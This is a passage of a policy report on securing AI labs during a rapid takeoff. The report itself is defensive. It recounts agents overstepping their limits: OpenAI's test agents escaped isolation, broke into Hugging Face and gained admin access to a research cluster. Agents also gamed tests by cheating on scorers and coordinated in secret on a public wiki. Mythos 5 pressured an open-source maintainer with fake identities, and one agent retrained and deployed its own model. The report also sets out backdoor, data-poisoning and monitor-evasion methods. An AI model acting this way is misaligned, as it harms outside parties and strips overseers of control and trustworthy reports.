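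OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but the device could have captured research secrets without access to the company's files. 凤凰网 reports that prosecutors say the device was planted around 28 September, so it may have been in place for about two days. A minute of speech amounts to roughly a kilobyte of text. Most of that would be useless to a rival, but a single meeting about a new training method could contain more than enough to pass Dean's threshold.

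Compartmentalizing files and accounts would not have stopped such a device. The lab would have needed to control who entered the room and what they plugged into its equipment, and to search the room regularly. OpenAI found the device quickly and said it used its own models to identify the device and trace its origin. By comparison, a listening device that the Soviet Union hid in a carved seal and gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945 went undiscovered until 1952.

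Office chat needs protection too. Dean lists messaging platforms such as Slack among the places where attackers could steal insights without an insider's help. An air gap around the research network would not protect research that employees also discussed outside it.

### Fewer people, more AI agents

Automation could greatly reduce the number of people who need to know a lab's secrets. Dean expected about 2,000 employees at the leading US company to have broad access to recent insights through 2026. As AI took over the research in 2027, this would fall to 200 and then to about 100 by the end of the year. Dean assumed that around 0.5% of the people with access would be leaking secrets to a foreign state, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The assumed rate peaks at 1% in 2026.

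If each of n people has the same independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak if 0.5% are compromised | Chance if 1% are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

Even a tenfold cut in staff would probably leave a spy among those who remained. With fewer people to recruit, attackers could put more effort into each, so the share of staff who are spies might rise. Dean assumes that stricter security roughly cancels this out. In the forecast, the company reaches the highest level of protection for secrets only in 2028, with the help of superhuman AI surveillance.

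Compartments limit the damage a spy can do. If the lab divided its 100 people into five separate groups of 20, the chance of a spy somewhere in the lab would still be 39% to 63%, but the chance of one in any particular group would be 10% to 18%. The lab could put its most important insights in one small group and accept a greater risk of losing the others.

No lab has yet run a fully automated research programme, so how AI agents would change this is harder to judge and has to be inferred. An agent doesn't attend conferences or take a job with a competitor. A lab could probably give each copy of an agent only the files it needs and delete that copy when the task is over. If other agents wrote and checked the summaries that pass between compartments, an exchange like Chen's might take minutes instead of days.

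Agents need to know what other agents have already tried. The simplest way is to keep their logs, code and notes in a shared memory that they can all search. That memory would soon contain more of the lab's research, including failed experiments, than any employee could remember. A thief who got in could use an AI model to find the most valuable few kilobytes.

A thief might not need direct access to the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal secret work to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from private projects by giving the assistant hidden instructions. A lab would have to make sure an assistant never had more access than the person or agent using it.

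Training creates a similar problem, because a lab would have good reason to train its next AI researcher on everything the current ones had learned, and that single model could then know the secrets of every compartment. From ISL2 upwards, RAND's scale calls for a review before a lab trains a model on sensitive insights, and for keeping such models inside the same protected area. In a takeoff, this could mean training separate models for separate compartments, which would take more computing power and might produce weaker AI researchers.

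Having the insights in one place also has an advantage, because the lab could keep the shared memory inside its air-gapped network and record every search, which it cannot do with people's memories. Employees could follow progress through short reports without seeing the methods. The insights would still be easier to steal than model weights because they take up less space, so the lab would have to be very strict about what people could read and carry out.

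### Whether secrecy is worth the cost

A rival may find the same idea independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks, while others remain valuable for years. They also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, whose models competed with leading US ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power for training. Part of that success came from DeepSeek's own ideas, so keeping a method secret in one country won't stop people elsewhere from making progress. DeepSeek's success also shows how much a good method can help a company with fewer chips. But the comparison is easy to exaggerate, because DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that its hardware had cost well over $500 million.

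During a takeoff, the value of secrecy would depend on how fast a rival was moving. If the rival was still working at today's pace, stolen insights could save it months, even after the lab had moved on to something better. A rival going through its own takeoff would probably find many of the same ideas soon. Against that rival, the lab would gain less from secrecy and lose more from the delays secrecy caused.

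Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. They may not realise that something they learned at work is a trade secret, and even a careful person can't forget it. Exit interviews and confidentiality agreements help mainly with people who want to follow the rules. A lab can best reduce this risk by limiting how much of the research each person sees. Where the law allows it, a lab could also pay departing researchers to wait six months before joining a competitor, which would be expensive but would cover the whole takeoff.

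The strongest objection to secrecy is that it can hide dangers from people who might notice them. The ISL4 rules on publications would make it harder for a lab's researchers to warn outsiders, and strict compartments could prevent a safety team from seeing how several projects fit together. METR's assessment of Anthropic has already shown this problem, because the company withheld from the public much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

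However, METR did see that evidence itself, and a lab can give a few trusted reviewers access without publishing its methods. On Dean's lower estimate of the share of people compromised, adding three reviewers to 100 employees would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 39% to 40%. The true increase could be larger, because reviewers would need to see more than most employees do. They would have to be exempt from the ISL5 rule that confines each person to one compartment, and this wider access would make them attractive targets for a foreign intelligence agency.

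## Protecting the training process from tampering and sabotage

A lab could keep its weights and methods secret and still lose control of its research if someone tampered with what its models learned. Such tampering works best when nobody notices. Sabotage stops or slows the work, for example by cutting the power to a data centre, and the lab usually finds out quickly. Some attacks are both tampering and sabotage, such as training a model on data that makes it less capable in order to slow the lab down. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this "model sabotage" and uses "model subversion" for tampering that makes a model serve the attacker.

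Testers can detect lost ability from benchmark scores and a consistent political bias by asking enough political questions. Behaviour that stays hidden during testing is much harder to detect.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a company's name. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software for most users but insert a subtle flaw when it recognises a government project. Testers who don't know the trigger could ask millions of questions without setting it off. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety limits.

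A model with a secret loyalty would advance someone's interests in many situations, without needing a trigger. To do so, it would have to understand its circumstances, make plans and conceal them. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not yet scheme for an attacker, but that later ones might. An attacker could use the same method as for a simple backdoor. Poisoned data that gives one model a crude bias might cause a more capable model to scheme, and in a takeoff those two models could be a few months apart.

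The attacker might also be one of the company's own executives. Banerjee and Aarne warn that recursive self-improvement could tempt executives to make a powerful model loyal to themselves. Senior leaders can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. Requiring several people to approve changes to a model protects against this only if the rule also applies to the chief executive.

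Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings often find backdoors that ordinary questioning misses, but attackers can design backdoors to evade those methods too. Banerjee and Aarne find that tampering gets less attention than theft or outages. Companies already pay to prevent outages because customers complain about them, but a company that sold a corrupted model would suffer only if someone discovered the corruption. RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, and nobody had produced an equivalent for tampering.

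### How a flaw could reach the next model

A corrupted model in an ordinary lab mainly harms the people who use it, but in an automated lab it also helps to build its successor. If the lab makes the new model by training the old one further, the new model keeps the flaw unless the extra training happens to remove it.

A model can also pass on a flaw through training data. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only when both models come from the same base model, which would often be true of successive models at one lab. A capable enough model could even corrupt a successor that shared none of its weights, by choosing bad data or writing faulty training code. AISI has pointed out that AI research assistants could sabotage future systems in such ways without any outside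 attacker.

Many flaws would probably fade. Starting again from a new base model and independently collected data would remove the easiest ways for a flaw to pass into the new model. Further training can also weaken a behaviour, especially one that makes the model worse at tasks the lab rewards. But a dormant backdoor does not affect ordinary work, so ordinary training does little to remove it. Anthropic has built experimental "sleeper agents" whose backdoors survived safety training.

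Each new model also gives the lab another chance to catch the flaw. Suppose a lab builds six models in succession and each audit has a 30% chance of finding an inherited backdoor. If the audits are independent, a backdoor that always passes from one model to the next will escape all six audits about 12% of the time. If it has only a 70% chance of passing to each new model, the chance that the sixth model carries it undetected falls to about 2%.

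Real audits would not be independent. If the lab uses the same method every time, a backdoor that gets past the first audit will probably get past the others, and the chance that it escapes detection could stay near 70%. A model with a secret loyalty might also help design the audits. A lab could reduce both problems by having a separately developed model, or one from another company, check the work.

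### Poisoned training data

The easiest way to tamper with a model is to leave poisoned data where a lab will collect it. Anyone can post data on the public web, but an outsider can't be sure that the lab will use it or that it will get past the lab's filters. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it. The insider can study the filters first, and the lab may check this data less carefully.

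An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning a very small share of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker would need 250,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, and a language model could easily write that many. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that these 250,000 would make up about three millionths of the training data for a model with 5 trillion parameters. This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as any in the experiment.

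The SL5 draft requires a lab to hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems. Automated detectors look for malicious content, and people review what the detectors flag. The lab also records which version of a detector checked each file, so it can recheck old data when detectors improve. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack, Phantom Transfer, that defeated an AI judge even when researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked.

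Making the detectors stricter would produce more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one token in 10,000 of a 100-trillion-token dataset, reviewers would have 10 billion tokens to read. At 250 words a minute, 500 people would need about six months to read them. The draft therefore lets a lab review only a sample, so people would never see most of the flagged data.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) tested how well such screening works. The researchers asked a Claude model to write training examples that would make a small test model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers had not intended. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behaviour in fiction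 and role-play.

The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But someone who stole a lab's filters could practise against them in the same way, so theft could make later tampering easier. Banerjee and Aarne advise labs to keep their filters secret and divide the work on them among teams, so that no insider knows the whole system. Labs can also occasionally add known poisoned examples to their data to check that the filters still catch them.

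Screening each batch of training data separately can miss a danger that appears only when batches are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned data alone and on mixtures of poisoned and clean data. In one experiment, the poisoned data consisted of number lists from a model with instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. A model trained on a mixture of these lists and clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a trigger, and never otherwise.

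Mixing in clean data had a smaller effect on harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, it raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7%, about the same as for the untrained model, to 15.7%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that the hidden behaviour is linked to the trigger rather than to the task. When every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data makes that distinction.

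A lab that tested a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone might therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was safe. Testing the batch with the rest of the data would be better, though no lab could try every combination. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and learned the behaviour through fine-tuning, so the effect in a full frontier training run is unknown.

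During a takeoff, much of the training data would come from the lab's own models and never pass through the staging area for outside data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each sample. If the lab later found that one of its models was corrupt, it would at least know which data to discard.

### Code and saved models

Training code relies on a large amount of third-party software. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component in the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for training AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July 2026 draft of NIST's SP 800-239, uses this case to illustrate the risk. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers to find threats that existing guidance does not cover.

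The SL5 draft's main defence is its rule that code running in weight enclaves must be signed, but a signature doesn't prove that a program is safe. Reviewers have to judge whether it is, and in a takeoff many would be AI models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can put material in code to compromise an AI reviewer. If a supplier's component is too risky, the lab can write its own version, but that takes time and can introduce new mistakes.

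The rule doesn't cover the experiments that AI researchers run outside the enclaves, and an attacker who altered the results could lead the lab to adopt a bad training method. Before acting on an important result, the lab could repeat the experiment on separate machines with separately written code. Computing power is scarce, so the lab could do this only for major decisions.

An attacker could also replace a finished model with a poisoned copy. A lab can detect this by comparing the file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with that of the approved model. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed checksum to compare against.

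Saving the weights after every step would leave a complete record, but a 100,000-step training run for a 2-terabyte model would need 200 petabytes of storage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest developing training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly. The auditor could then start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of training and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Today, repeating a training run usually gives slightly different results, which makes such a check unreliable.

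### Chips and firmware

A spy who altered a chip in the factory could bypass all the protections that depend on it. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because intense demand has shortened the time between new designs. The SL5 draft tells labs to hold suppliers and their subcontractors to the same security rules, buy from several manufacturers where possible, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It also requires labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

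Testing a sample of chips is more likely to catch a widespread defect than a few altered chips. If a spy had altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the lab tested 1,000 at random, it would have about a 10% chance of picking any of the altered ones. For a 95% chance, it would have to test about 26,000. Even then, the tests might not detect a carefully hidden change.

Attackers can also change a machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. Many servers have a small management processor that lets staff restart them and update their firmware remotely, even if the operating system has failed. Malicious firmware can remain after staff reinstall the operating system and replace the disk. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which stops most outsiders. But the lab then depends on the manufacturer's security,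 because anyone who stole the signing key could sign malicious firmware and the chips would accept it.

Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults such as silent data corruption, in which a chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips pass factory tests and that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. If an attacker corrupted an occasional calculation, the lab might mistake the error for the work of a defective chip. A lab can run a calculation on two chips and compare the answers, but two chips with the same altered design might make the same mistake. Checking every calculation this way would also halve the lab's computing power.

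A lab could not correct most of these weaknesses during a six-month takeoff. Chip makers must include security features before they finalise a design, and a lab that discovered a problem in its existing chips would have few replacements. It could move the most sensitive work to machines it trusted more, but that work would then have less computing power.

### Power and cooling

Guidance is thinnest for supporting equipment such as power and cooling systems. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on either could shut down a data centre, but they leave these systems to a separate project. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far secure areas at different sites should be isolated from shared power, cooling and fire suppression. A lab could therefore follow both drafts closely and still let outsiders reach the system that controls its cooling pumps.

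The best-developed defence is to make training recover quickly. A lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and resumes from the latest one after a failure. If it saves one every hour, a brief power cut sets training back by at most an hour plus the time to restart. An attacker who destroyed electrical transformers or cooling equipment could do much more damage, because replacements might take longer to arrive than the whole takeoff would last.

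Protection against theft can make sabotage easier. The SL5 rule that keeps each weight enclave in one building also gives a saboteur a single place to attack. Training across several sites could survive the loss of one, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on the links between them. A lab could compromise by storing encrypted checkpoints at a second site with enough chips to continue training. It would then have a second set of weights to guard, and would have to either leave some chips free or interrupt other work in an emergency.

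Backups also give little protection against tampering that happened before the lab made them. If poisoned data entered training in the second month and the lab discovered it in the fourth, a recent checkpoint would contain the same flaw. The lab would have to go back to a copy from before the poisoning and repeat or carefully check everything it had built since.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

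States have sabotaged other countries' weapons programmes. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They thought a similar attack on AI was unlikely when they wrote, but expected the motive to grow as AI became central to weapons and national power.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and so would have little to gain from trying.

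Rivals could start by spying and covertly interfering with training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or power plants, and eventually to physical strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. These measures are meant to reduce the risk that an attack comes as a surprise or escalates into a wider war.

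The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the timing differs. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait until after an attack to retaliate. Sabotage has to happen before the rival project succeeds, so a government that waits for certainty may lose its chance. The government would also struggle to know when to act, because even the lab may find it hard to date the start of a takeoff, and there may be no visible event that everyone agrees crosses the threshold.

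Sabotage might also achieve too little to be worth the risk. A lab with good backups could resume after a few weeks, and its researchers would still know their methods. A physical strike might delay the lab longer but could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat might not be believable. Supporters of using sabotage as a deterrent can reply that even a moderate chance of losing a long training run might persuade a government to negotiate.

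A short takeoff would strengthen the motive to strike early. A country that fell behind in a ten-year race could hope to catch up or reach an agreement, but in a six-month race it might fear that the leader would soon have cyber defences it could not defeat and copies of the best model in several places. A strike would be most likely to succeed in the first weeks, when the country would have the least evidence of what the leader was doing.

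Suppose an intelligence agency needed two months to confirm that a takeoff had begun. If r = 1.2 and the first doubling took one month, the lab's software would by then be about four times as efficient as at the start. After another two months of diplomacy, it would be about 30 times as efficient as at the start. A government that expected this might act on weak evidence, especially if it thought the leader wanted lasting military dominance.

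The lab's own government could make the opposite mistake and retaliate for an ordinary fault. A failed training run might result from a bug, a defective batch of chips or a covert attack, and investigators could need weeks to find out which. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets first in importance, but the government must be able to identify attackers to deter them with the threat of punishment.

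Sensible precautions against theft could alarm a rival. If a lab suddenly isolated its research network, restricted its staff and stopped releasing models, it might look from outside as if a takeoff had begun. A rival would have less reason to see these measures as a sign of a takeoff if the lab had adopted them years earlier. Inspections could also help, but only if both governments had agreed on them before the six months began and inspectors could confirm what a project was doing without learning how to copy it.

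## When the AI agents doing the research are a security risk

In an automated lab, AI agents would write most of the code, start most of the experiments and use most of the chips. Agents already do some of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Walls, vetting and encryption keep outsiders away from a lab's secrets, but the lab has to give these agents access so they can do the research.

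Security teams have long planned for employees who abuse their access, but copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they all share any flaw in the model. Running many copies also means that rare behaviour happens regularly. If a lab ran 100,000 agents that each finished ten tasks a day, and an agent overstepped its permissions in one task in a million, the lab would have about one case a day, or 180 during a six-month takeoff. Testing the model on 10,000 tasks beforehand would have given the lab only a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour.

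### Hijacking, overreach and hidden goals

An agent might harm the lab because an attacker has hijacked it, because it exceeds its permissions to complete its task, or because the model has goals of its own. These causes require different defences, and the evidence for each cause also differs.

An attacker can hijack an agent by putting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. Researchers have shown that this works on real products, including a GitHub assistant that revealed private code in 2025. A foreign intelligence service that hijacked a research agent would have an insider without taking years to recruit one.

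Overreach is the best documented of the three. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five of them, the agent's attempt to hide it could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent on the list had effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs.

A model with goals of its own would pursue them across many tasks and hide them from the lab. For example, it might try to pass its preferences on to its successor. There is much less evidence that models do this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with parts of the work. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the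 models are now several generations old and a model that hid its goals well might have passed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began as a test of hacking skill. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

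The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

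For a lab in a takeoff, the break-in to the research cluster is the more worrying part, because agents with that much control could interfere with other research. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been doing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

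Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

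Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One stopped because it had no authority to touch a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent, which had no authority either, posted "GO" on a shared board and set a six-minute deadline. An outsider who could post on that board might have been able to direct agents in the same way, so agents that tend to exceed their authority can also be easier to hijack.

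OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. Some of the probing earned higher rewards, so training reinforced it. An automated lab would be especially vulnerable to this because it would train new models quickly and people would see little of the behavior being rewarded.

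The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That helps ChatGPT's users, but a lab has to train and test its newest models before it has built a product around them. OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach and added safeguards.

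### AISI's July test

A few weeks later, UK AISI had an incident of its own during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

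In the worst incident, between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents that had not been hijacked themselves also tried to hijack other people's AI tools by planting instructions for them. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

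AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its limits. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The agents misused access they already had, and none tried to break out of AISI's isolated test machines. A lab would have to worry about the same kind of misuse by its research agents.

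AISI then examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The agent resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 trials.

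UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) compared seven models. Six of them often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it was more likely to suspect it was being tested. A lab therefore can't clear an agent for sensitive work by asking what it would do. The paper concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

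Agents sometimes act alone and don't try to hide what they did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside firm had misconfigured a test. In a separate assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic found that each involved a single agent that never tried to conceal the evidence.

### A message board on an old German wiki

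On 24 May, OpenAI's agents had also begun posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June but briefly resumed in early July.

The posts became public only because outsiders looked for them. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that researchers including the head of the nonprofit Nightingale found them in late August, several weeks after OpenAI had learned of the activity. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names.

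The agents exchanged test answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator deleted their pages, they made backup copies. The known harm was small, mostly unwanted edits and the work of removing them. The agents also tried to tamper with the site. One outside security researcher called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description. The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is the names they used, traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and repeated visits by OpenAI employees afterwards.

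Ars Technica describes the activity as probably part of a hacking test, in which testers ask models to behave like hackers. But according to OpenAI's own records, similar behaviour began in ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent tried to get round its internet restrictions to finish a spreadsheet. On 12 May, another agent, which needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, sent the first message on OpenAI's internal service.

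There are probably more cases. Within hours of the wiki report, volunteers began finding other sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Overreach is enough to explain all three incidents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, argues that calling agents rogue treats software like a person and hides more important problems. But in the Hugging Face attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. An agent can gather the access it would need to pursue a lasting goal of its own without having such a goal. Cotra, who helped investigate, thought that another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside the company.

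### An agent that replaced its own model

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, an agent changed the model it ran on without having to break into any systems, unlike the agents in the incidents.

Irregular ran two copies of an open-weight model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain-English requests into "kelp", a database language Irregular had invented for the experiment. Because the model had never seen kelp, the application scored 0% on the test questions. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, training tools, the model's weights and the system for deploying new models.

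The agent worked out that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed the application and every future copy of the agent. Agents were more likely to suggest fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. The more capable models suggested fine-tuning without any hint, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

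Retraining can also have unintended effects. In further experiments, Irregular showed that a model could absorb sensitive information during an update and repeat it later without access to the source, and that an update could remove a refusal the model had learned earlier. Either change would spread to everything that used the shared model.

An automated lab would resemble this experiment in that its agents would have access to weights and training tools, because their job would be to improve models, and the same model might power thousands of them. But a careful lab would not let an agent put a new model into service on its own, as Irregular's agent could. The experiment also used small, quick changes to an existing model. An agent might fine-tune a model unnoticed, but it could hardly start a three-month training run without someone noticing that the chips were in use.

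### How cheating spreads

Before the attack on Hugging Face, cheating had spread from agent to agent. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to one agent that had asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. Agents with many different tasks then worked together on cheats that would help all of them, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

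Something similar happened on a smaller scale in AISI's July test. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Neither incident was a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how many of these agents would have cheated without the others' influence.

In a lab whose agents read one another's work, cheating can spread if enough agents see each cheat. Suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a 40% chance of copying it. If two agents see each cheat, it leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the habit dies out. If three agents see it, the average is 1.2, and the habit spreads. An automated lab would probably use shared memory, where hundreds of agents might see the same result. The true chance of copying is unknown and probably depends on the model and the task.

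Cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into a server, but it could still damage the lab's research. If one agent made a training method look better than it was and other agents copied the trick, the lab could waste weeks on a false improvement.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Computer security has dealt with untrustworthy insiders for decades, and its basic principles also apply to AI agents. One is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its current task requires. At OpenAI, many agents shared one login to the internal service that became their message board. Separate logins with narrower rights would have made it harder for them to find one another's messages. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third among their priorities for AI security.

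People could not grant these permissions one at a time. If 100,000 agents each asked for new access once a day and each decision took a person two minutes, the lab would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days. It would have to set permissions in advance for each kind of task and have people judge only the exceptions. Agents doing unusual research, often the most valuable kind, would then wait the longest.

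Isolation limits how far a problem can spread. OpenAI had separated its agents from the internet and from one another, but they all used the same internal service, which had an internet connection. So every shared tool in a lab, including a shared research memory, is also a possible route from one agent to another. Brockman wants systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once for a catastrophe to happen, but that helps only if the controls don't all depend on the same service.

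Changes to weights and infrastructure need separate approval, so that the agent that makes a change can't also deploy it. Irregular recommends first deciding whether an agent may modify a model, then testing and approving the result as a separate step. A lab running thousands of experiments a day could not do this for every experimental model, but it could for the few that would take over other agents' work, and for changes to the systems that enforce permissions. If the approver were another copy of the same model, it might share the flaw that led to a bad change.

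### How far defences against states would help

The first version of the SL5 standard lists misaligned AI among its threats but has no measures specifically for it. This may matter less than it seems, partly because many defences against a state don't depend on who the attacker is. An outbound bandwidth limit slows the theft of weights by a spy or by the lab's own model. The rule that only signed code may run in a weight enclave would stop Irregular's agent from training its replacement there without permission. A research network with no outside connection would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face.

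The same network would not have kept them out of OpenAI's own research cluster. Defences against states mainly keep people and programs away from the weights, but the lab's agents run on those weights and need access to code and experiments to be useful. The agents would probably also write and check much of the security software. Gekker and colleagues warn that traditional security measures may no longer be enough when agents act against the systems they run on. AISI is more optimistic about standard precautions, but its advice is for organisations that such agents might attack from outside.

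A model with goals of its own might pursue them by recommending a worse experiment or deliberately overlooking a fault in its successor's training data, without stealing anything or breaking any access rules. Permissions can't prevent such sabotage, because the agent would be doing work the lab had assigned to it.

A lab can vet an employee for months and widen that person's access over several years. If it produced a new model every month during a six-month takeoff, it would have to decide six times how much access to give a system it had tested for only a few weeks.

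## Detecting an attack and responding in time

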